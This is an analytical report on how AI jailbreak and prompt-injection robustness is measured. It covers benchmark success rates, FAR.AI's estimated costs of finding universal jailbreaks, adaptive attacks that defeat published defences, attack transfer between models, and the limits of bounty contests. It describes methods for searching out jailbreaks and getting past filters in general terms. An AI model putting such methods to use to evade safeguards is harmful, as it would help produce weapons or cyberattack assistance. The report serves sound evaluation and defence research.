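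Anthropic has since retired the benchmark built from the first competition because its models did so well that the results no longer distinguished them. The Opus 5 card uses a newer benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models, and reports the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. The last column below shows what that chance would be if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

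| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

As in CAISI's test, repeated attempts helped less than the simple formula predicts. They still made the attacker six to eleven times as likely to succeed. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

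Anthropic has a stake in the result of this comparison. It tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the rival services may have had some switched on, which should have favoured the rivals. But after the second competition, Gray Swan gave developers the attacks that people had made on their models, so a developer could have trained against similar ones.

OpenAI's own tests rank the GPT-5.6 models differently from Anthropic's. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect attacks succeeded on 3.77% of attempts against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest of the three models. In Anthropic's results, Luna was by far the weakest, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts. The ranking evidently depends on which attacks are used.

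Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding and 0.54% in computer use. Shade broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios but only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios, which accounted for all of its 15 or so computer-use successes. A company using such agents would have a serious problem or possibly none, depending on whether they did that one task.

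Results for older models varied more between kinds of work. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a coding test with 200 attempts. In a computer-use test, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, which fell to 57.1% with safeguards on. In coding, 7% of Shade's attempts against the later Opus 4.8 succeeded with thinking on, and 17% with it off. The newer model may have been weaker, or the attacks may have improved.

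Safeguards around the model can make a large difference. Anthropic had professional red teamers attack browser agents in 129 test environments, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, they hijacked Opus 4.8 in 81 environments and Opus 5 in 11. After Anthropic added filters that check what the agent reads and what it is about to do, the red teamers hijacked Opus 4.8 in one environment and Opus 5 in none. By the earlier rule for tests with no successes, Opus 5 with these filters could still be vulnerable in about 2% of similar environments.

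Some doubt remains even after a much longer run of failures, such as the 6,000 failed injection attempts in a public challenge that Willison (2026) discussed. He accepted that training had made such attacks much harder, but he still advised against using an agent anywhere an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed. Even if future attackers are no better than the ones who tried, 6,000 failures are statistically consistent with a success rate of up to one in 2,000.

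In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing its own comparisons of AI models. Within 15 attacks, it compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop some of the tests, but its model came last, so the results don't appear to favour it. The choice of model can affect the risk of hijacking far more than whether an attacker gets one attempt or 15.

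### From a success rate to a number of hijacks

A company can use a published rate to estimate how often its agents will be hijacked:

expected hijacks = pages read × share of pages that are hostile × success rate per hostile page

Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 web pages a month and one page in 1,000 contains an injection, so the agents read 100 pages with injections each month. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the company should expect 0.2 hijacks a month, or 2.4 a year. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, it should expect about three a month. If each page is an independent attempt, the chance of at least one hijack in a month is 18% with Opus 5 and 96% with Sol. Over a year, the chance with Opus 5 rises to 91%.

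The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and the answer changes in direct proportion to it. A company's agents might encounter many hostile pages if they read job applications or product reviews, but almost none if they read only the company's own documents.

The calculation also assumes that real injections are as effective as the benchmark's. Many will be cruder, and the attackers won't know what the agent is doing when it reads them. But the benchmark may not be the right test for web browsing. In Anthropic's browser test, 3.7% of the red teamers' attempts on Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards. Using that rate raises the estimate from 0.2 to 3.7 hijacks a month for the same model and number of hostile pages. With safeguards on, the estimate would be much lower, but there were too few successes in the test to estimate how much lower.

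The chance of a hijack also depends on whether the attacks are independent, and they may not be, because one attacker can put the same text on many pages. Suppose one attack in 500 always works on this agent and the rest never do. If 100 hostile pages carry independently chosen attacks, the agent has an 18% chance of being hijacked at least once. If all 100 pages carry copies of one attack, that chance falls to 0.2%, but an attack that works will hijack the agent 100 times. The expected number of hijacks is 0.2 in both cases.

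## How cheaply can automated search break a safeguard?

People wrote most of the attacks counted so far, but a program can send thousands. Its running cost is easy to work out because developers charge for their models by the token. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI used automated search in July 2026 to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for leading models from four companies.

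### 1,500 attacks on each model

FAR.AI started with 67 jailbreak techniques, most of which it adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and a few of which it invented. The techniques combine in more than 100 million valid ways, far too many to test, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red teamer choose another 500. All of these attacks were static, meaning they did not change in response to a model's replies.

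The attacks had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half the requests asked for specific technical help, and the rest were more general but plainly malicious. Three automatic graders judged each reply. A reply counted as a success only if it complied, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list.

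Running every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so FAR.AI screened the attacks first. It tried each attack on eight requests in each subject and continued in that subject only if the attack worked on at least four. It then tried the attack on 24 new requests and, if it worked on half of those, on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72.

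| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Grok sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When FAR.AI asked it each of the 180 technical requests ten times, it gave a harmful answer to 15 of them at least once. Gemini and Sol each did so for one request, and Fable 5 for none.

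The two weaker models resisted attacks much better in biology. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. Expert-guided attacks also found none for Grok 4.5, although ten had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a $58 attack on Grok that extracted harmful information in every subject, but the paper's $58 figure is for a jailbreak that only has to be universal in one subject.

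Filters may explain why biology was different. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, Grok's service blocked more than 80% of them before the model started to reply, and Gemini's blocked nearly all of them. Neither service blocked any of the explosives or cybersecurity requests at that stage, while Fable 5's service blocked every request in all five subjects. But Sol's service blocked fewer than 3% of the chemical requests before the model started to reply and still resisted every attack, so a developer can evidently stop these attacks at a later stage.

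The biology result is also less certain than the others because the graders were strict. Human reviewers checked 600 replies and concluded that the graders missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of every attack's successes, even a biology attack that always worked would score only 67%, which is below the threshold. Ten attacks qualified against Grok 4.3, so the graders can't have been that strict with every attack, but they may have disqualified some that worked. This is less of a worry for Fable 5 and Sol, because the reviewers found no missed jailbreaks in 200 randomly chosen replies from earlier Claude and GPT models.

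The previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI also resisted all 1,500 attacks. The result is notable to Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, who until recently was fairly pessimistic about defences against this kind of misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. But all 360 requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect result. The leaderboard doesn't show how many harmless requests a developer had to block to do this well.

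### Where the $58 comes from

FAR.AI calculated the $58 average by dividing what it spent on running random attacks against Grok by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found, which implies it spent about $3,700 in total. The average for cybersecurity alone was $24.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries candidates in random order and stops at the first one that proves universal. It multiplies four quantities:

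cost = price per request × requests per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy

The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than four. Confirming a candidate that passes takes 103 requests in total. Suppose a request costs 10 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first check, and one in 50 is universal. A candidate then needs 17.5 requests on average (8 + 0.1 × 95), and finding a universal jailbreak takes an average of 50 candidates, or 875 requests, which cost $87.50. If the attacker skipped the quick check and gave every candidate the full test, the cost would be $515.

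The redundancy term raises the cost estimate when the successful attacks are variations on the same idea. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* calls Grok's 448 universal jailbreaks "distinct", but attacks built from the same 67 techniques can have a lot in common. Counting near-copies as one weakness is a sensible way to judge how exposed a model is, but it makes less sense in a cost estimate, because a near-copy would work just as well for an attacker picking at random from FAR.AI's own collection.

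| Subject | Grok 4.5, with quick check | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with quick check | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cybersecurity | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

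For Fable 5 and Sol, the estimate is more than $14,200 in every subject.

FAR.AI claims that the cost of breaking the models varied more than a hundredfold, comparing the $58 average with the $14,200 from the second estimate. If both figures come from the second estimate, $14,200 is about 70 to 140 times Grok's cost in the four subjects where Grok failed, and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. For an attacker who skips the quick check, the ratios fall to 15 to 20 for Grok and two to seven for Gemini. The true gap could be much larger, since $14,200 is only a minimum, but the hundredfold figure depends heavily on assumptions about how the attacker spends money. The ranking of the models is more reliable, because it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

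The estimation method also changes which subject looks weakest. Cybersecurity was Grok's cheapest subject to attack by the simple average but the most expensive of the four by the second estimate, possibly because many of the successful cybersecurity attacks were near-copies.

### Why $14,200 isn't a price

When a search finds nothing, the formula would divide by zero, so Timm and colleagues assume three successes among the candidates they tested, which is about the most they could plausibly have missed by chance. The same rule turned 3,000 hours without a breach into a claim of about 1,000 hours per breach.

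The result mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. Fable 5's bound in chemistry is $14,200, the same as Grok's in biology, although nothing suggests that the two safeguards are equally strong. If FAR.AI had tested ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have risen about tenfold without any change to the model.

The bound is also compatible with a large number of jailbreaks. Finding none among 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a success rate of up to about three in 1,000. At that rate, more than 100 million combinations would include at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and one in four attackers would find one within the first 100 candidates, at less than a third of the average cost.

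Other kinds of attacker might spend less. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they say cost more to run but can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that an automated search had beaten two of the strongest public safeguards, one of them for about $330 and with 660,000 queries. An operator reviewing accounts might notice that many queries, however.

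A human expert might also cost less than $14,200. The UK institute, helped by its grey-box access, often broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards within hours. A specialist charging $300 an hour for ten hours would cost $3,000.

Other attackers would have to spend more than FAR.AI estimates, because the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit and count only the fees for running the target model. They exclude FAR.AI's work building the toolkit and any accounts an attacker might lose. FAR.AI acknowledges that its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not the market price of one.

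A jailbreak that is easy to find isn't necessarily dangerous. Timm and colleagues checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate. They also warn that some of the chemical and explosives requests may have legitimate uses. Ease of discovery is only one of four scores in the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

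### A minimum standard for developers

FAR.AI published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" with the leaderboard. A model meets it only if no known or easily discovered attack built from the 67 techniques can reliably get practical help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, but a developer whose model fails it has no good technical excuse, because other companies already use, and have publicly described, defences that stop these attacks.

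This is a sensible minimum, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. But the word "reliably" leaves a gap. On the leaderboard, an attack that works on 70% of the requests in a subject doesn't count as universal, though it would still be very useful to an attacker. A developer could also prepare for the standard by training against combinations of these techniques. That would block some real attacks, but it would make the test a less accurate measure of how well the system resists other attacks.

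FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models. The July results are already out of date as a guide to what customers use, because Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon and xAI has released Grok 4.7. A newer model from the same company isn't always better defended. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects.

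Other rankings suggest that the order can change quickly. When F5 (2026), a company that sells security products, added new models to its index in August, Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In a later ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third. F5 uses different tests from FAR.AI, so this doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would pass FAR.AI's. iAfrica reports, without giving figures, that Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

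Some models do worse than any on the July leaderboard. FAR.AI's *News* page describes a May 2026 test of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in which low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject. A public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged.

### OpenAI's 700,000 hours of computing

OpenAI used much more computing power to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The search took more than 700,000 "A100e GPU hours", each equivalent to an hour on an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI. Running it on 1,000 of these chips would take about 29 days. At an assumed rental price of $1 per chip-hour, it would cost $700,000, about 190 times what FAR.AI appears to have spent on its random search against Grok.

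The $700,000 is OpenAI's total for several search methods, and OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks they found or how soon the best one turned up. The best one could have appeared on the first day, so $700,000 isn't necessarily the cost of a jailbreak for GPT-5.6.

The best jailbreak barely lowered Sol's score on CyberGym, whose tasks can take hundreds of steps with software tools. It succeeded on 83% of the tasks with nothing blocked but on only 10% with the original safeguards on, so the safeguards stopped about seven eighths of what it would otherwise have achieved. The remaining eighth is still a lot for a model this capable, and an attacker may need only one working exploit.

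After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the attack's success rate on those tasks fell to 0%. This is useful because anyone who had found the same attack would have to look for another, but the result doesn't show how hard another would be to find.

Suppose a system has 20 equally well-hidden weaknesses and a search finds one. Once the developer repairs it, finding another takes only about 5% longer on average. If the system had just two weaknesses, repairing one would double the average search time. The old attack's success rate falls to 0% in both cases, so it doesn't show how many weaknesses remain. It would be more informative if OpenAI repeated the whole search after the repairs and reported how much computing it took to find the next jailbreak. The company says it will keep running automated attacks while the model is in use, so it may already have this information.

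The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the automated search came before those rounds. If most of it did, people could still find weaknesses in an afternoon, even after 700,000 hours of computing.

A similar problem affects GPT-Red, an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections. OpenAI says GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. The company then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which made it highly resistant to them. This is progress against one very strong attacker, but an attacker that uses different methods might find weaknesses that GPT-Red's attacks didn't test.

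### What automation does to expert hours

Automation lets experts do the work once and reuse it. Suppose a red teamer spends 500 hours building a search tool, which then breaks a new model in two hours. She could truthfully report either two hours or 502. If she uses the tool on 50 models at two hours each, the average is 12 hours per model, including the time spent building it. Anyone who gets a copy of the tool needs only two hours per model.

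FAR.AI's results suggest that skill still matters a lot once such a tool exists. About one in 16 random attacks was universal against Grok, compared with more than three in four of the expert's. Against Gemini, one in 56 random attacks was universal, compared with nearly half of the expert's. The expert chose one set of 500 attacks for both models, without tailoring it to either.

That large improvement in the success rate saves an attacker very little money. An unskilled attacker with the toolkit can find a universal jailbreak for Grok for $58 on average, so an expert's advice can save them at most that much. The expert didn't reveal different weak subjects either. Ranking ten combinations of model and subject by success rate gave nearly the same order for random and expert-guided attacks (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order). So the developer of a poorly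 defended model may learn most of what it needs to know about where to start by spending a few thousand dollars on random search.

The developer learns much less from the test if the model is well defended. Fable 5 and Sol resisted both sets of attacks, so the test can't show how much skill would help against them. The UK institute's success against GPT-5.6 suggests that skill helps a great deal, although the institute's testers also had better access and could adapt their attacks.

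As automated search improves, expert hours therefore measure a narrower range of weaknesses. If a developer fixes every weakness a program can find and then brings in experts, the experts' hours measure only how hard the remaining weaknesses are to find. But the experts use programs too, which shortens their times.

A useful report would include the hours spent, the number of queries, the amount of computing used, and whether the testers already had the search tool when they started.

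## Do results carry over to other attackers and other models?

In July 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak, which suggests that finding one costs more than $14,200. Before the model's launch that month, the UK AI Security Institute had attacked GPT-5.6 in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Both results can be correct because the two teams attacked in very different ways.

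### Why two teams disagreed about GPT-5.6

Both groups tested cybersecurity, where the institute found jailbreaks and FAR.AI found none, so the choice of subject doesn't explain the disagreement. But their tasks differed. FAR.AI sent each request as a chat message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and graded the reply. Some of the institute's jailbreaks kept the model working as an agent on long jobs, such as finding software flaws. A long job gives the filters more chances to intervene, so the institute probably had the harder task.

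FAR.AI also set a strict standard for success. Timm and colleagues found that their graders missed 11.4% of the real successes in cybersecurity, so an attack had to work on about 85% of the requests to reach the 75% threshold. OpenAI doesn't say what threshold the institute used, so a jailbreak that passed one test might have failed the other. But according to OpenAI, the institute's jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, so they were probably more than marginal successes.

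The version tested matters more. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, after working to block the jailbreaks the institute had reported, and FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of July 13. FAR.AI may therefore have faced a better-defended system. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the institute expected to find similar jailbreaks after the repairs. The two groups' results had also differed for GPT-5.5. The institute broke an early version of that model's safeguards in six hours, and FAR.AI later tried 1,500 attacks and found nothing.

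That leaves the testers' skill, their access, and whether they could adapt. FAR.AI's comparison of expert and random attacks isolates one kind of skill, knowing what usually works, which helped a great deal against Grok and Gemini but not against Sol. However, the expert had to spread the 500 attacks about evenly over 23 basic approaches and couldn't revise any after seeing Sol's replies. The experiment therefore didn't measure the ability to work out why an attack failed and fix it, which is probably most of what the institute's specialists were doing.

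The institute's testers were skilled, could adapt, and could read the safety reasoner's written reasoning. Nobody has published a test of Sol that changes only one of these factors, so it isn't known how much each contributed. Some evidence hints that adaptation matters most. Timm and colleagues say that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the best-defended models, whereas OpenAI's automated search, which did adapt, found a jailbreak that partly worked on Sol before repairs.

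A better experiment would have half of the institute's team attack Sol through an ordinary account while the other half used the privileged access. Until someone runs it, FAR.AI's result applies to people who combine known techniques and move on when those fail, while the institute's result applies to specialists with privileged access. Many serious attackers would fall between these groups because they could adapt their attacks but couldn't see the filters.

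### What happens when attackers adapt

Better evidence on adaptation comes from research prototypes and security products. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

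The attacks all followed the same loop, in which a person or program proposed an attack, saw how well it did, and changed the promising versions. For eight of the defences, the researchers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents that comes with ready-made injections. They compared one of these fixed injections with an automated search that could make up to 800 queries on each of 80 tasks. The table gives the results for seven of the defences, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

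| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
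| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

(MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent tries to take the same action. The medians leave out tasks on which the search failed.)

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. Data Sentinel, a detector with a reported miss rate near zero, failed every time. The attacks also succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which both rely on special training, and 98% of the time against RPO, a protective instruction written by a program.

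A zero success rate for a fixed attack is almost no evidence that a defence works. The fixed attack also had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, yet the adaptive search succeeded on 75% of that model's tasks. A developer who had added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini and tried only the fixed attack would have reported perfect protection. FAR.AI's zero for Sol is stronger evidence because FAR.AI tried 1,500 varied attacks instead of one template, but those attacks were still static.

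The results also depend on which model a defence protects. The fixed attack beat Spotlighting 28% of the time on Gemini and 1% on MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences like Spotlighting, which only change the instructions, add no robustness. That holds for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the adaptive search's success rate from 75% to 47%. This looks like a real effect, although the researchers say results vary a lot between runs.

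One comparison isolates the effect of what the attacker knows. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without being told how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it the paper and the code. Knowing the design eliminated most of the failures, but the attack usually worked without it. If the same were true of GPT-5.6, the institute's inside knowledge would have saved it time but would not have been the reason it succeeded. That is far from certain, because OpenAI's system has several layers and MELON is a single mechanism.

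Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence would hold against an attacker with plenty of computing power, not how much effort it would take to break. They studied each defence in isolation, without an operator who could close accounts, and often let the search use a filter's confidence score. They left out defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted, because their attacks would have failed on most of the chosen tasks. Such agents can do fewer kinds of work, but they are a reason not to conclude that adaptive attackers can beat every defence.

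### Five hundred people against one search program

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked AgentDojo agents for $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five defences. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Shorter attacks scored higher, so people kept shortening attacks that already worked.

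The researchers could compare people with the search program on 29 scenarios. For each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69%. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

So the crowd's 100% success rate doesn't describe any individual attacker in it. If five people each beat 60% of the scenarios, and their successes are independent, together they will beat about 99% (1 − 0.4^5). A developer who has to withstand everybody should plan for the crowd's result. A company worried about one particular criminal would learn more from individual scores, but only three people in this competition produced complete ones.

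The comparison was also uneven because the program had one run at each scenario, while dozens or hundreds of people might try the same one separately. The researchers think more runs would help the program a lot. By 2026, automated attackers had improved, so the 69% is a poor guide to how people and programs compare now.

### Attacks carry over from strong models to weak ones

An attack built for one model sometimes works on another, which researchers call transfer. In the 2025 competition on 22 models, attacks that beat the more robust models usually worked on the weaker ones too, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to share weaknesses. One attack template, with only the request changed, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

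Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer more closely after the 2026 competition. They picked 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and reran them on all 13 models and two new ones. Of these attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, but only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

How often an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Many attacks succeeded about as often when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten. Attacks that had beaten Qwen worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

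Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. But the same pattern would appear without any particular shared weakness if attacks simply differ in strength and models differ in how much they can withstand. An attack strong enough to beat Opus would then usually beat Qwen too.

Whichever explanation is right, the direction of transfer matters for measuring effort. Once someone has broken the strongest model, breaking the others takes very little extra work, so adding up the hours measured separately on each model will overstate the total. Transfer from open-weight models to commercial products would have the opposite effect. Anyone can download an open-weight model and practise attacking it in private for as long as they like. If those attacks usually worked on commercial products, the hours an expert spends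 attacking the product would leave out most of the real effort, and no operator would see the preparation.

It is therefore only partly reassuring that attacks developed against Qwen failed against Opus. Contestants had no reason to make those attacks stronger than they needed to be to beat Qwen. Someone practising on Qwen to attack Opus would keep strengthening an attack until it beat Qwen easily, and that attack might transfer better.

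Dziemian and colleagues publicly released 95 of the attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that hadn't worked on any closed model, presumably to avoid publishing a working attack on a commercial product. Because of that selection, the released set isn't evidence that closed models resist attacks built for open ones. It would contain no attacks that worked on a closed model, however common they were among the rest.

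Contestants who reuse attacks across models also inflate the transfer rates. Suppose people invent 100 attacks that work on model A, try them all on model B, and find that 20 work. Those 20 count as attacks that beat B. When researchers run B's attacks on A, all 20 succeed, so the transfer rate looks like 100%, but only because the attacks came from A. Attacks invented for B alone might have worked on A half as often. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that contestants could adapt a successful attack for other models, and they removed exact duplicates only when the attack was repeated against the same model in the same scenario.

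Reuse can't explain the 0% success rate for Qwen's attacks on Opus, because it would have raised it. But it casts doubt on the rates of 44% to 81%, which also come from only 44 attacks. A 44% success rate on 44 attacks is statistically consistent with a true rate of about 30% to 59%, and that range would be wider if a few people wrote most of the attacks.

### Schneier's case against contests

Long before jailbreak challenges, companies offered prizes for breaking their encryption and treated an unclaimed prize as proof of security. Schneier (1998) called this "a terrible way to demonstrate security" in "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests", an essay in his cryptography newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He gave three reasons, which apply to AI to different degrees.

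He argues that contests are usually unfair, because contestants aren't told the design and the rules define a win arbitrarily. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they count any weakness as a finding. In the 1980s, the inventors of a cipher called FEAL offered a prize for decoding one file. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly by other methods.

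AI challenges also define winning arbitrarily. In Anthropic's first bounty, a jailbreak that answered nine of the ten questions counted as a failure. Keeping the design secret is easier to justify, because outsiders attacking ChatGPT don't know how its filters work either. But designs can leak, and Schneier lists several ciphers that people broke within months of learning the design, some after years of wide use. A challenge with a secret design measures the effort needed while the design stays secret. This is one reason the institute's tests with inside access are useful.

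Schneier also complains that nobody controls the analysis. He asks whether ten people working 100 hours each add up to 1,000 hours, since they may all have tried the same things or may not have been competent. Pooled crowd hours have this problem, as a competition run by Nasr and colleagues illustrates. On the same task, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 28.8% of the time without the Spotlighting defence and 43.7% with it. This is probably because different people attacked the defended version, or because the same people had got better by then, rather than because Spotlighting made the model weaker.

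Organisers of AI challenges can do more about this than Schneier could have expected, because they have a record of every attempt, while the sponsor of a 1998 contest did not know what the losers had tried. Dziemian and colleagues used their records to find five families of near-identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the five families each came from a single person.

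Schneier's complaint that prizes are too small to pay for an expert's time is weaker for AI. He put a competent cryptographer's time at $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize paid for only two weeks' work, which wasn't enough even to read the code. Breaking a good cipher can take years, which no ordinary prize would cover. At double his rate, to allow roughly for inflation, OpenAI's current $50,000 bounty pays for 200 hours, so an expert who expects a one-in-five chance of winning should be willing to spend about 40. People who fully broke the two earlier versions of Anthropic's filters took an average of 27 hours on one and 100 on the other, so the bounty might just be worth an expert's time.

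Small prizes also matter less when somebody wins. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes, which at $250 an hour would have paid for two hours of work on each of the 40 challenges, and people still beat every challenge. Schneier argues against drawing conclusions from a contest that nobody won, so his argument doesn't weaken a result like this one.

*Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), an emailed reply to Schneier, argues that some people who can break a product will say nothing, wait for it to ship, and then use what they learned for a much larger reward. Keeping an attack secret is harder with a hosted AI model, because the attack runs on the company's computers and leaves a record, but the company still has to check that record. In the 2026 agent competition, contestants asked the judges to score only about 67,600 of their 271,600 attempts, and any success they didn't submit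 wouldn't have counted. Records also can't show an attack that someone thought of but saved for later without trying it.

Large prizes, invited experts and published transcripts address some of Schneier's objections. Prizes attract more skilled people. Inviting experts and recording their hours deals with his worry about who was trying. Anthropic partly did this when it invited 405 people to its first bounty. Published transcripts let outsiders check whether contestants explored many approaches or repeated a few. OpenAI prevents this check by putting everything its bounty participants find under a non-disclosure agreement, though it has an obvious reason not to publish working jailbreaks for biology.

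Schneier accepted some contests as fair, including the public competition to choose a new US encryption standard, in which researchers could study every design in full. He thought contests could produce useful information as long as nobody used them to measure security. Another 1998 reply with the same title points out that a company has a strong interest in learning how good current attacks are, and that a contest can help it learn this even if the contest proves nothing about safety.

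In his view, a system earns trust by being analyzed extensively. People trusted the best ciphers because experts had studied them for years or decades. This is the hardest part of his argument for AI developers to answer, because a cipher stays the same while people study it, but a model may be replaced within months. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and began replacing it with Astra in September. Testers keep their experience from one model to the next, but the hours they spent failing to break the old model are much weaker evidence that the new one is secure.

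### How a challenge differs from a real attack

A challenge can make an attack look harder or easier than it is, and sometimes the same feature of the challenge does both. The table compares the effort measured in a typical challenge with the effort a capable attacker would need against the same system once deployed. Nobody has measured the size of most of these errors, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

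| Difference | Challenge | Real attack | Measured effort is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Modest, and often only for the first winner | Possibly worth far more to the attacker | Too high, because many skilled people stay away |
| Time | Ends after days or weeks | Continues for as long as the attacker likes | Too low if averaged over winners, because slower successes never happen |
| Skill | A few experts among many beginners | One capable person or team | Too high if organisers pool everyone's hours, too low if they count only the winners' |
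| Feedback | Often immediate scores, and sometimes a view of the filters | Usually only the product's reply, or nothing | Too low |
| Freedom from punishment | Failed attempts usually cost nothing | Failures may cost accounts or attract the police, unless nobody is watching | Too low |
| Goal | A fixed set of questions or actions, judged by a grader | Whatever the attacker needs, and it has to work | Too high if one answer is enough, too low if the attacker needs correct help with a whole project |
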